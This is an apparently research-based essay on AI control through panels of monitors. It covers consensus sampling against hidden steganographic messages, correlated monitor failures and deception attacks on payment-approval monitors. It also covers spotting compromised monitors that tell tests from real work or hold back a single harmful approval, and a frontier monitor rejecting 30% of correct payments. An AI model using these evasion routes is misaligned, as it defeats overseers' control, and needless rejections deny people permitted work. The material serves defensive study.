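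The agent also must not be able to get a new committee by resubmitting a rejected command. If it can, a δ of 1% gives it a 63% chance of meeting at least one bad committee in a hundred attempts, while a δ of one in a million gives it a one in 10,000 chance. *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* addresses a similar problem, in which an attacker could keep generating random numbers until one produced a favourable committee. It prevents this by using trusted hardware that generates a number only once per period.

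Random selection also stops helping if an attacker can compromise the members after the draw. In Algorand, nobody else can tell that a member has been selected until it sends its one vote. In the analysis by Benhamouda and colleagues, the member then replaces its signing key, so compromising it afterwards gains the attacker nothing. The deployed software replaces keys less often, after each iteration.

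AI monitors are harder to protect in this way. Secrecy prevents attacks on particular monitors, but every selected monitor reads the record of the agent's work, so the agent can use that record to try to influence all of them without knowing which ones they are.

Finally, the monitors in the pool must be independent of one another. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of marketplaces in which AI agents trade services, points out that agents judging others' work may share models, prompts or tools and therefore make the same errors. Suppose a pool's thousand monitors run on only ten models, each of which has a 30% chance of being compromised. The expected β is 30%, as in the table. But there is a 15% chance that five or more of the models are compromised, and then a random committee is bad at least half the time. The overall chance of a bad committee is about 10% instead of one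 in a million. Enlarging the committee hardly changes this, because it reduces the risk of an unlucky draw but not the risk that β is higher than estimated.

Few overseers could assemble hundreds of capable models that are separate in this sense. Random committees seem better suited to large pools of human reviewers, or to networks of independent operators where the main worry is dishonesty among the operators rather than a flaw in the models.

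### Comparing probabilities instead of verdicts

Voting also can't catch every bad output, however large the committee, because even an honest monitor can't always recognise one by looking at it. A model can hide a message in ordinary-looking text or images (*steganography*) or plant a security flaw in a long program. In some cases this provably can't be detected from the output alone.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) compares how likely several models would have been to produce a given output. If only one model would have written a program, the program may have something wrong with it, even if nobody can identify the problem.

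Their method, *consensus sampling*, uses n models, of which the overseer hopes that at least s are safe, without knowing which ones. It runs for up to R rounds:

- It picks one of the n models at random, and that model writes a response.
- It calculates the probability that each of the n models would have written exactly this response.
- It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these figures, divided by the average of all n.
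- If it rejects the response, it starts another round. After R rejections it *abstains*, meaning that it returns nothing.

Suppose three models, two of them assumed safe, would write a certain clean-up command with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 40%. The two smallest probabilities average 25% and all three average 30%, so the method accepts the command 25/30, or 83%, of the time. If a compromised model would write some other command 90% of the time and each safe model would write it once in a million times, the method accepts that command about three times in a million.

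The main guarantee is that the risk of an unsafe response is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In one round, the chance that a given response is both proposed and accepted is the average of its n probabilities times the acceptance probability. This product equals the average of the s smallest probabilities, which can't exceed the average for the s safe models. Summing over all unsafe responses shows that one round is no riskier than a safe model chosen at random, so R rounds are at most R times as risky. If the safe models give an unsafe response once in a million times, ten rounds bring the risk to at most one in 100,000. The proof works for any definition of "unsafe", so the definition doesn't have to be written down.

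Each round requires one model to write a response and n models to read the record and the response and calculate a probability. With three models and the 20,000-token record, a round costs about 6 cents plus the cost of writing the response. The overseer also needs access to the models' probabilities, which providers don't always offer. Models that reason at length before answering are harder to use, because many lines of reasoning could have led to the same answer.

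### Why safe models can make the method abstain

Let Z be the chance that a single round ends in an accepted response. All R rounds then fail with probability

> (1 − Z)^R.

Allowing more rounds makes abstention rarer but raises the limit on risk. If Z is 10%, abstention occurs 35% of the time with a maximum of ten rounds and 1% with a maximum of 44. The 44-round version, however, allows up to 44 times the safe models' risk. It stops after about ten rounds on average, which would cost roughly 60 cents in the backup example if the models had to reread the record each round.

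Z depends on how much the safe models *overlap*. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all possible responses, of the smaller of the two probabilities they assign to each response. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never give the same response. Kalai and colleagues show that if most of the models are safe, Z is at least the overlap of the safe models divided by s. For example, if two of three models are safe and their overlap is 20%, Z is at least 10%.

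The limit of one half applies here too, because if at least half the models are compromised, they can make the method abstain every time by assigning zero probability to whatever the safe models write. The guarantee about risk needs only s safe models, even if they are a minority.

Safe models can overlap very little in long responses. Imagine two harmless models that would write reports with the same meaning but in different styles. At each of twenty points, one model chooses the first of two wordings 90% of the time and the other chooses it 10% of the time. If the choices are independent, the overlap is less than one in 100,000, so the method would almost always abstain. Real models may overlap more, because a model tends to continue in the style it started with, but Kalai and colleagues still call low overlap a crucial limitation.

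They expect more overlap where the possible answers are tightly constrained. A short command might qualify, but a thousand lines of code probably wouldn't. One suggestion is to have a small model, which is unlikely to be hiding anything, write the final response using short hints from the larger ones.

In a test of consensus sampling with images, two sources were ordinary copies of one image model, and a third used the same model to hide a fictitious credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 attempts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The two safe sources were identical, however, so the test avoided the problem of overlap. Even so, theory predicts a Z of only one half here, because the third source assigned zero probability to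 every ordinary picture.

### A version that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant called Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns a response. It keeps the rejected responses and their acceptance probabilities. If all R rounds fail, it shortlists up to s responses with the highest acceptance probabilities. It scores each one by adding up the n − s highest probabilities the models gave it, and returns the response with the largest sum. This is meant to ignore compromised models that assign very low probabilities to good responses. But if a bad response makes the shortlist, the rule also seems to favour it when compromised models assign it very high probabilities.

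The new bound on risk is the old one plus (1 − Z)^R × ρ, where ρ is the chance that this last step returns something unsafe. The paper treats the extra term as negligible because Z is greater than zero and R can be large. With the two stylistically different models, though, (1 − Z)^R stays close to 1 for any practical number of rounds, so the bound is little better than ρ. Kalai and colleagues had already proved that any method that never abstains has this problem to some degree, because in the worst case it can be at least 1/Z times as risky as the safe models.

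The experiments in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* seem to favour the new version strongly. With fewer than half of the models compromised, 83% of requests ended with a response from a safe model, compared with 20% for the original method. But the original abstained on 72% of requests, and abstentions count against it in this comparison. Only about 8% of its requests ended with a response from a compromised model, while the new version's figure was 17%. When the compromised models colluded, the figures were about 16% and 32%. (The compromised models were simulated, and the paper didn't check whether their responses were actually harmful.)

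Which version is better depends on what an abstention costs. If each one led to a five-dollar human review, the original method's abstentions would cost about $3.60 per request. The new version would save that money, but about twice as many requests would end with a response from a compromised model. For an action such as deleting backups, the review is probably worth paying for.

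## What if the monitors fail together?

Most of the calculations so far assume that monitors make mistakes independently. If monitors tend to make the same mistakes, adding more of them adds overhead but reduces the risk much less than the formulas predict. Engineers faced this problem long before language models, when they tried to protect software against bugs.

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system acts on the output that most versions agree on. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The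 students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. Yet on some inputs, eight failed at once. Even if every program had failed independently on 1% of inputs, which is worse than any of them did, eight would fail together only about once in five billion cases. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. When they asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

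Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli raise a more general problem that doesn't depend on who was right. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they argue that at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need, experiments can't establish that separately written versions fail independently. An overseer who wants a guarantee that a group of monitors will fail no more than one time in a million has the same problem.

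### How many independent votes is a panel worth?

Language models share many of their mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. A hundred people had labelled each question, and their most common answer counted as correct. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. In a simulation of nine models with similar error rates but independent errors, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine real models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent.

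The *correlation* ρ between two monitors' errors measures this overlap. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same questions. To see what it does to a panel, record each monitor's result as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let σ² be the variance of one such result. The variance of the panel's average then includes n terms of σ² from the individual monitors and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ² from the pairs:

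> variance of the average = (nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For m independent monitors, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of *effective votes*:

> m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Kohli measured an average correlation ρ of 0.391, so the nine models provided 9/4.13, or 2.18, effective votes. As the number of models n grows, the number of effective votes m approaches 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here. Five of the models provided 1.96 effective votes on average, so the other four added only about 0.22.

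*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the same formula to models that choose the better of two responses. The main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, which made the ten judges worth 3.51 independent votes. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were much more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.41 votes.

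| Average correlation | 3 monitors | 5 monitors | 10 monitors | 100 monitors | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.206 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

At a correlation of 0.206, an overseer needs seven monitors to match three independent ones, so reading the record of the backup job costs 14 cents instead of 6. No number of monitors can match three independent ones at a correlation of 0.391.

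Using monitors from different companies doesn't necessarily reduce shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different providers shared about as many errors as three of Google's Gemini models. Mixing strong and weak models helped more, because the errors of a frontier model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07. A panel of six frontier models and five small ones was worth 3.83 independent votes, twice as many as the six frontier models alone.

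But more effective votes don't always mean better decisions. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while the three frontier models, with 1.41 effective votes, were right 93.3% of the time. The formula describes how much a panel's average error varies and doesn't account for how accurate its members are.

A large panel can also work well despite having few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check product labels in an online shop. The 21 combinations were equivalent to about 2.6 effective votes, yet their majority agreed with the final labels 95.0% of the time and did better than any single combination. That figure is somewhat inflated, since experts normally reviewed a label only if the majority disagreed with it. Still, when an expert checked 400 of the unreviewed labels, only 3% were wrong. Three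 models with one prompt each also did slightly better than one model with three prompts (91.8% against 89.9%).

Kohli's result may overstate the problem for monitors, because a third of the questions came from those on which people disagreed most. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable answers that a narrow human majority rejected. But in his tests of more sophisticated voting methods, such as weighting the models by accuracy, the methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even when they had access to the correct answers.

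### What copies of one model can't fix

Running one model several times is the easiest way to get more verdicts. Watts and Sokol tested this in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, using a customer-service chatbot that had to keep a password secret. Six copies of a model checked each answer, and the system sent it only if at least four approved. Under the simple assumption that all bad answers were equally easy to catch, 2.2% of the approved answers should have been bad, but the actual figure was 3.2%.

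Some bad answers are harder for the checkers to catch than others, and these make up a growing share of the bad answers that remain as the checks get stricter. A forecast that allowed for this predicted 4.2%, which was too pessimistic, but that is the safer direction to be wrong. The two forecasts differ more on cost. Each tenfold reduction in bad answers adds about 3.5 times the cost of an unchecked answer under the simple forecast and 13.4 times under the other.

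Both forecasts assume that enough copies can eventually catch any bad answer. If some bad actions fool every copy, the risk can't fall below a certain level. *The Honest Quorum Problem* proves that if a group of copies is large enough to authorise an action by itself, the chance of executing a bad action is at least the chance that the whole group wrongly approves it. This is because the gateway has the approvals it needs whenever that shared failure happens. Adding more copies doesn't make the shared failure any less likely.

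When monitors fail together, the miss rate can stay well above what independent errors would suggest. In the earlier example, seven monitors with five required approvals let only about 0.9% of bad actions through, even though one was compromised and each of the others missed 17%. Now suppose the other six are copies of one model, that 5% of bad actions fool all of them, and that each copy independently misses about 12.6% of the rest, which keeps its overall miss rate at 17%. The same seven monitors then let 5.3% through. Adding more copies, at 2 cents each, can bring this closer to 5% but never below it.

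### Why average correlation isn't enough

Two panels can have the same error rates and the same correlations but fail very differently. Suppose each of three monitors misses 10 out of 100 bad actions, and each pair of monitors shares two misses. In panel X, all three monitors miss the same two actions. In panel Y, each pair misses a different two, so no action gets past all three. Both panels have about 2.5 effective votes.

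| | Bad actions executed, two approvals required | Bad actions executed, three approvals required |
|---|---|---|
| Panel X: all three share the same two misses | 2 | 2 |
| Panel Y: each pair shares a different two | 6 | 0 |

Which panel is better depends on the voting rule, and an overseer can't tell which it is from the average correlation. Hossain and colleagues similarly found in experiments that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as the majority vote became less reliable. An overseer therefore needs to know which monitors can fail together.

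### Listing the monitors that can fail together

A *fail-prone system* is a list of the sets of monitors that may fail together. Malkhi and Reiter used such lists in their work on quorum systems, and Zanolini applies them to AI monitors.

Suppose monitors A, B and C run the same model, while D and E each run a different one. If the overseer expects at most one model to fail at a time, the list of sets that could fail together is {A, B, C}, {D} and {E}. A majority vote isn't safe, because A, B and C can get a bad action executed by themselves. A better rule is to execute an action only if its approvals don't all come from a single listed set. Approvals from A and D are then enough, but approvals from A, B and C are not.

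The rule is safe because the monitors that wrongly approve a bad action all belong to one listed set. It is also live if the monitors that remain after one set fails don't all belong to another. So for factual questions and a single gateway, the condition is that

> no two listed sets together contain every monitor.

If two sets together contain every monitor, no rule can be both safe and live. The argument is the same as for two monitors when either could be compromised, with each monitor replaced by a set.

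The earlier counts are special cases. If any f monitors may fail, the list contains every set of f monitors, and two of those sets can cover all n monitors unless n > 2f. When several gateways must agree, no three sets may cover all the monitors, which requires n > 3f. When a correct verdict comes with evidence, it is enough that no single set contains all the monitors.

A list can also show where money is wasted. In the example, B and C add nothing to the guarantee, because they fail whenever A does. Keeping only A, D and E lowers the reading cost from 10 cents to 6, and the system still tolerates the failure of any one model.

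### Model families and evidence sources

Monitors can share a source of evidence as well as a model. If several models read the same false document, they may all be fooled by it, however different they are. Zanolini represents both kinds of overlap with a grid, in which each row is a *family* of models built on the same base model and each column is a source of evidence. With three families and three sources, there are nine monitors.

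Suppose that one family and one source may fail on the same action. If these are family 2 and source 2, the grid looks like this:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | works | fails | works |
| Family 2 | fails | fails | fails |
| Family 3 | works | fails | works |

Five of the nine monitors fail, since the row and the column have three monitors each and one in common. Five votes are a majority, so a bad action would be executed. Requiring six approvals prevents that, but then the four working monitors are too few to approve a good action.

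Giving some monitors more weight doesn't solve the problem, because a weighted vote can be both safe and live only if the failing monitors always hold less than half the total weight. There are nine possible combinations of a bad family and a bad source, and each monitor fails in five of them. The failing monitors therefore hold five ninths of the weight on average, so in at least one combination they hold at least that much.

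The rule based on the list works. The four remaining monitors come from two families and two sources, and no single row and column contain all four. Any two listed sets leave at least one monitor uncovered, because together they include at most two rows and two columns. All nine monitors are necessary, because if one were missing, two listed sets could cover the other eight.

Five monitors are enough if no two of them share a family or a source. One bad family and one bad source can disable at most two monitors, and the other three are still a majority. Fewer than five can't work, because any two monitors may fail together, one through its family and the other through its source. With four or fewer, two such pairs include every monitor, and either pair could be the one that failed.

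The case with four families and four sources falls in between and requires seven monitors. One family reads only the fourth source, and each of the other three families reads a different pair of the first three sources.

| Families and sources available | Monitors needed | Reading cost at 2 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of each | 9 | 18 cents |
| 4 of each | 7 | 14 cents |
| 5 of each | 5 | 10 cents |

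So greater variety lowers the cost of reading. Its effect on the total cost depends on the cost of finding a fifth capable model family and a fifth separate source, if they exist.

### How many separate sources are there really?

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, count the smallest number of underlying faults that could affect enough reviewers to get a change approved. Suppose a change to a company's servers needs approval from three of five reviewers, and three of the reviewers rely on the same monitoring data. One fault in that data could lead all three to approve the change, so the count is one. This is a cautious estimate, because a reviewer who sees false data may still judge correctly.

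A vote of any size can have a count of one. For example, three models from different developers count as one if they all read the same corrupted data feed. He and Yu also prove that adding reviewers can't raise the count if the number of required approvals stays the same, because the three that share the feed can still authorise the change by themselves. To raise the count, the overseer has to give the reviewers separate evidence or change the approval rule.

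*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the facts behind an action, such as a payee's name and account. It counts the fewest organisations an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all the evidence for a fact. If two countries copy a name from the United Nations sanctions list, the three lists count as one source, because corrupting the UN's entry affects them all. To recover the right value when k sources are corrupt, a system needs at least 2k + 1 separate sources, which matches the 2f + 1 rule for monitors.

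Real records often fall short of this. Pandey and colleagues examined 70,966 entries on sanctions lists and found that only about 15% had three or more separate issuing authorities, while roughly three quarters had only one. They also checked 450 software packages for separate evidence of where their code came from, and none had three independent sources. Both figures probably overstate independence, because the analysis couldn't detect every hidden dependency.

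With two sources, requiring both to agree is safe if at most one is corrupt, but it is not live, because the corrupt source can prevent agreement. With one source, no rule for combining evidence helps, and the gateway must rely on something it already trusts, such as an approved list of accounts. Pandey and colleagues add that if a single model reads all the sources, that model is a shared cause of failure.

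### A test on payment approvals

In 2026, Zanolini tested whether AI monitors fail in the patterns that the grid predicts. Each of the twelve monitors paired one of four small open models with one of three sources: an invoice e-mail, the company's own record of the supplier, or the supplier's web portal. The monitor read its source and decided whether a proposed payment was correct. In some tests Zanolini tried to deceive monitors into approving fraudulent payments, and in others to make them reject correct ones. Zanolini pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and success criteria before running it.

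In the pilot, two of the sets that failed together covered all twelve monitors, which seemed to mean that no rule could work, but both had failed by rejecting correct payments. The sets that approved fraudulent payments were much smaller, and each consisted of the monitors that read one corrupted source. Zanolini therefore replaced the single list with two, one for wrong approvals and one for wrong rejections. A safe and live rule exists if no set from one list, combined with a set from the other, contains every monitor. When the lists specify only how many monitors can fail in each way, this is the earlier condition that counts e and u separately.

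A second study, with new payments and stronger attacks, confirmed that monitors approved fraud together only when they read the same source. Whether they belonged to the same family made almost no difference. These results suggest that the system should execute a payment if monitors reading at least two different sources approve it.

| Rule | Frauds executed | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
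| Approvals from two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Best weighted vote | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Any five of twelve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Majority (seven of twelve) | 0% | 57.1% |
| All twelve | 0% | 99.3% |

Nearly all the correct payments in this comparison faced an attempt to block them, so every rule should block fewer correct payments in ordinary use. If each human review cost five dollars, the first two rules would differ in cost by about 33 cents per payment under the comparison's conditions.

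Counting approvals does badly when many monitors are fooled. One corrupted source can produce four wrong approvals, so a simple count has to require at least five. But the strongest blocking attacks fooled eight to ten of the twelve monitors, which left only two to four to approve a correct payment. The two-source rule can accept a payment with only two approvals if they come from different sources.

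### When the two-source rule fails

The two-source rule did not pass every test. Zanolini had also wrongly predicted that a safe and live rule would exist for all the attacks in the second study. One attack made ten of the twelve monitors reject correct payments. The other two still approved them, and both read the invoice. A corrupted invoice could make the same two approve a fraudulent payment, so the gateway couldn't distinguish the two cases. Zanolini reports a negative result for the twelve models, following the criteria set in advance.

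Adding a thirteenth monitor solved the problem for the attacks in the study. This monitor was an ordinary program that compared the payment with the company's record of the supplier, so persuasive text couldn't mislead it, although a false record could. Under the attack that had broken the rule, the program and the two remaining models gave approvals from two sources. With all thirteen monitors, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best counting rule.

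One such program isn't enough against an attacker who can persuade every model and corrupt the record that the program reads. Zanolini calculates that staying live with b corrupted records requires 2b + 1 programs on separate records, so one corrupted record requires three. For payments whose details all appear in structured records, those three programs could do all the monitoring without any models, as Zanolini acknowledges. They would cost almost nothing to run. Models are necessary when the evidence is in ordinary language or the question requires judgement.

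### Do ordinary mistakes predict failures under attack?

The formula for effective votes uses the errors that monitors make when nobody is trying to deceive them. Zanolini found that these errors didn't predict which pairs of monitors would fail together under attack. In the second study, the rank correlation between these errors and joint failures under attack was −0.113, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none. Whether two monitors shared a source was a better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.698.

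This limits what an overseer can learn from the results of Kohli and Hossain and colleagues. A panel worth 3.5 votes in ordinary use may be worth only one against an attacker who corrupts the document that all its members read. The evidence against the formula isn't conclusive, though, because Zanolini's monitors made few mistakes without an attack, which left little data for measuring ordinary correlation. The formula is still a reasonable guide for accidental errors.

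In further tests that were not pre-registered, Zanolini found that three stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, resisted almost every attempt to persuade them, although a corrupted source still misled them. Three copies of Argon, each reading a different source, executed no frauds and blocked no correct payments when two approvals were required. The same arrangement with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model that was much easier to persuade, blocked 34.5% of correct payments. So three copies of one model can be a cheap and effective panel if they read separate evidence and the model is hard to deceive. Shared failures still set a lower limit on how often such a panel fails, but these attacks did not expose that limit.

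Strong models can also be too cautious. Opus rejected 30% of correct payments when the evidence looked tampered with, while the other models in that test rejected none. Only the monitors reading the suspicious source reacted this way, so the monitors reading the other two sources could still approve the payment.

The study covered only one artificial task, and its pre-registered part used small models. Most of the attacks on the frontier models were designed for weaker ones, and the search for attacks tailored to Opus cost only about $76. The three sources were separate by design, and figures from Pandey and colleagues suggest that such separation is unusual. An attacker who corrupts two sources can defeat the rule, and no rule of this kind catches a payment that nobody should have requested if it matches every record. Zanolini also didn't test questions on which honest monitors may disagree.

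All the monitors in these experiments were fooled, not compromised, which is the most important limit for an overseer worried about compromised monitors. If one source is corrupt and a monitor on another source is compromised, their approvals satisfy the two-source rule and the fraud is executed. Zanolini tested a stricter rule that can withstand this because it requires at least two approvals from outside any single source. It executed no frauds, but it blocked 13.2% of correct payments, compared with 0.9% under the two-source rule, even though none of the twelve monitors was deliberately withholding approval.

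## Can compromised monitors be found and removed, and does that lower the cost?

Outvoting compromised monitors adds the same cost to every action for as long as the system runs. To tolerate two of them, a company pays for five readings of the record, when a single monitor known to be honest would need only one. Finding and replacing the two bad monitors would be a one-time cost, and might let the company run fewer monitors afterwards. Monitors that constantly block good actions or contradict themselves are easy to find, but one that waits months to approve a single disastrous command shows almost no sign of being compromised before then.

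### Monitors that test one another

In 1967, before Byzantine faults had a name, Preparata, Metze and Chien described a system whose units test each other and report which ones are faulty. A central program then has to work out which reports to believe. The model assumes that a working unit always tests correctly, while a faulty one may report anything. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022) reviews the field that grew out of this work, *system-level diagnosis*.

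Hakimi and Amin proved in 1974 that identifying up to t faulty units among n requires n ≥ 2t + 1, and that at least t others must test each unit. With only four monitors, two of them compromised, the monitors in each pair could pass each other and fail the other pair, and the results would be the same whichever pair was compromised. The number of testers matters because compromised testers can report false results. If t is two and only B tests A, a compromised B makes it impossible to tell whether A is compromised too.

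Suppose there are five monitors in a circle, up to two of them are compromised, and each tests the next two. D and E are in fact compromised, and the overseer receives these reports:

| Tester | Reports |
|---|---|
| A | B is honest, C is honest |
| B | C is honest, D is compromised |
| C | D is compromised, E is compromised |
| D | E is honest, A is compromised |
| E | A is compromised, B is compromised |

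If A is honest, then so are B and C, and C's reports identify D and E as compromised. If A is compromised, at most one other monitor can be. C accuses both D and E, so if C were honest, there would be three compromised monitors. C must then be the second compromised monitor, which makes B honest. But B vouches for C, and an honest monitor wouldn't vouch for a compromised one. So A is honest, and the compromised monitors are D and E.

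The two conditions aren't always sufficient. To tell two possible sets of culprits apart, some monitor outside both sets must test a monitor that belongs to only one of them. Dahbura and Masson proved this exact condition, which *The g-good neighbor conditional diagnosability of locally exchanged twisted cubes* (2018) restates. The circle of five satisfies it for every pair of sets, but some other ten-test arrangements don't.

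Larger groups need many more tests. If up to 49 of 100 monitors may be compromised, 49 others must test each monitor, which takes 4,900 tests. *Corruption Detection on Networks* (Alon, Mossel and Pemantle, 2015) shows that the number of tests per monitor doesn't have to grow with the group if the overseer can accept leaving a small share of monitors unclassified. This requires that most monitors are honest and that the tests leave no large part of the group nearly cut off from the rest.

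The method links any two monitors that vouch for each other. An honest monitor never vouches for a compromised one, so each linked cluster is either entirely honest or entirely compromised. If well over half the monitors are honest, one cluster contains more than half the group and must be honest, and the overseer can use its members' reports to classify nearly all the others. If only slightly more than half are honest, the overseer can still identify most monitors, but the computation may take impractically long. In a large grid where monitors test only their neighbours, the overseer may be unable to identify even one honest monitor with certainty, even when 99% of the monitors are honest.

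These figures apply to tests chosen in advance. An overseer who can choose each test after seeing the previous result needs far fewer. Alon and colleagues mention a puzzle about finding the 51 working machines among 100 and leave the solution to the reader. One way is to build a chain:

- Start with any machine, and have a new machine test the last one in the chain.
- If the new machine vouches for it, add the new machine to the end. If not, discard both. At least one of the two is faulty, so working machines remain in the majority.
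- Continue until every machine is in the chain or discarded. Each machine in the chain vouches for the one before it, so if any of them works, the first one does. Most of them work, so the first one must.
- Have the first machine test all the others.

This takes at most 99 tests to find a working machine and 99 more to classify the rest, or 198 instead of 4,900.

For AI monitors, the quality of tests is a bigger problem than their number. An honest model may find nothing wrong with a compromised one that behaves well throughout the test. Alon and colleagues leave open what happens when honest testers sometimes err.

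### Tests with known answers

An overseer who can prepare cases with known answers doesn't need the monitors to judge each other, or an honest majority. The gateway mixes these cases with real work and compares the verdicts with the answers. If a monitor gives a wrong verdict on a share p of the tests, the chance that it makes no mistake in k tests is (1 − p)^k. To catch it with 95% probability, the overseer needs

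> k ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Share of tests answered wrongly | Tests needed | Cost at 2 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $0.58 |
| 1% | 299 | $5.98 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $59.90 |

This calculation treats a single wrong answer as proof that a monitor is compromised, but honest monitors make mistakes too. Anthropic's monitor missed 17% of bad actions. Suppose a compromised monitor makes the same mistakes and deliberately approves enough other bad actions to raise its miss rate to 18%. Telling it apart from an honest monitor, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 15,600 tests on bad actions, or $312 per monitor. Deliberate rejections are easier to spot because honest monitors rarely reject good actions. About 1,000 tests are enough to tell a rejection rate of 1.4% from the usual 0.4%.

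The argument also fails if the monitor can tell tests from real work. A monitor that recognises 90% of the tests and answers those correctly reduces its error rate on tests from 1% to 0.1%, so catching it takes 2,995 tests instead of 299. If it recognises all of them, no number is enough. Real cases that a person has already reviewed make the most convincing tests and need no preparation. But few of them will involve seriously bad actions, so the overseer has to invent some that do, and invented records are probably easier to recognise.

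If testing lets the company go from five monitors to three, it saves 4 cents per action, or $40 a day at a thousand actions a day. Giving each of the five monitors 299 tests costs about $30, which the company recovers within a day. Giving each 15,600 tests costs $1,560, which takes 39 days to recover. But a compromised monitor that misbehaves only when it sees one particular command would pass either set of tests, so good results are a weak reason to plan for fewer compromised monitors.

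Removing compromised monitors is more certain to reduce calls when those monitors reject good actions to force extra calls. In a group of five, replacing two such monitors with honest ones would bring staged calling back down from 4.8 calls per action to just over three. Such monitors are also easy to catch, because an honest monitor that wrongly rejects 0.4% of good actions, independently each time, would reject three in a row only about once in 16 million attempts.

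### Auditing a registry of AI agents

*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) measures the cost of detection compared with outvoting. It studies SAGA, a system in which a central registry, the Provider, records who owns each AI agent and enforces rules about which agents may contact each other. The Provider applies fixed rules instead of judging actions, so it resembles a gateway more than a monitor. The paper considers what to do if the Provider may be compromised.

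One method is to audit the Provider by making requests whose correct outcome is known. For example, an auditor registers an agent, revokes it and then tries to reach it, or registers two agents that aren't allowed to communicate and checks that the Provider blocks communication between them. The other method is passive: a separate program compares each request and response with the resulting database change, and raises an alarm if they don't match within a short time.

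| Protection | Requests handled, compared with no protection |
|---|---|
| Passive monitoring | about 95% |
| Audits | about 85% |
| Full Byzantine fault tolerance | about 1% |

These figures are for the most common kind of request, with audits making up a quarter of all traffic. The difference is much smaller as a share of the time a user waits for an agent. Contacting the Provider took about 2.5 seconds with full Byzantine fault tolerance rather than 0.3, while the language models took 8 to 34 seconds in the three test tasks. Laws and colleagues therefore also propose a mixed system that gives the strongest protection only to the agents that need it most.

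The speed of an audit depends on how often the Provider misbehaves. If each cycle lasts δ seconds and has m checks, each of which meets an attack with probability α and recognises it with probability r, the average time to detection is

> δ / (1 − (1 − αr)^m).

In the experiment, the Provider tampered with 30% of requests, and three useful checks ran every 15 seconds. If the checks always recognised tampering, the formula gives an average detection time of about 23 seconds. If the Provider tampered with only 1% of requests, that would rise to more than eight minutes. Passive monitoring caught every attack in the experiment after a brief delay, but it depends on trustworthy logs and an exact rule for what should happen. Such a rule exists for revoking an agent, but not for questions of judgement.

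The audits also work only if the Provider can't tell an auditor from an ordinary user. Laws and colleagues recommend that auditors use the same software as everyone else and vary their timing. Once an audit finds a problem, the operator can restart the affected part from a trusted copy while users pause their agents, but this can't undo what happened before the restart.

### Acting first and checking later

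Detection can add so little overhead because it doesn't have to delay answers. In *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2006) propose letting one machine answer each request immediately while others check the answer later, when they are less busy. One honest machine is enough to detect a fault, so a system with up to f faulty machines needs f + 1 in total, compared with 3f + 1 for a protocol such as PBFT. For one faulty machine, they count 6 messages per request instead of 29, including the request and the replies.

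The drawback is that the system acts on wrong answers before anyone notices them. Haeberlen and colleagues say that detection isn't enough for serious and irreversible failures, such as deleting all copies of an important document. The backup command is such a case, so monitors have to approve it in advance.

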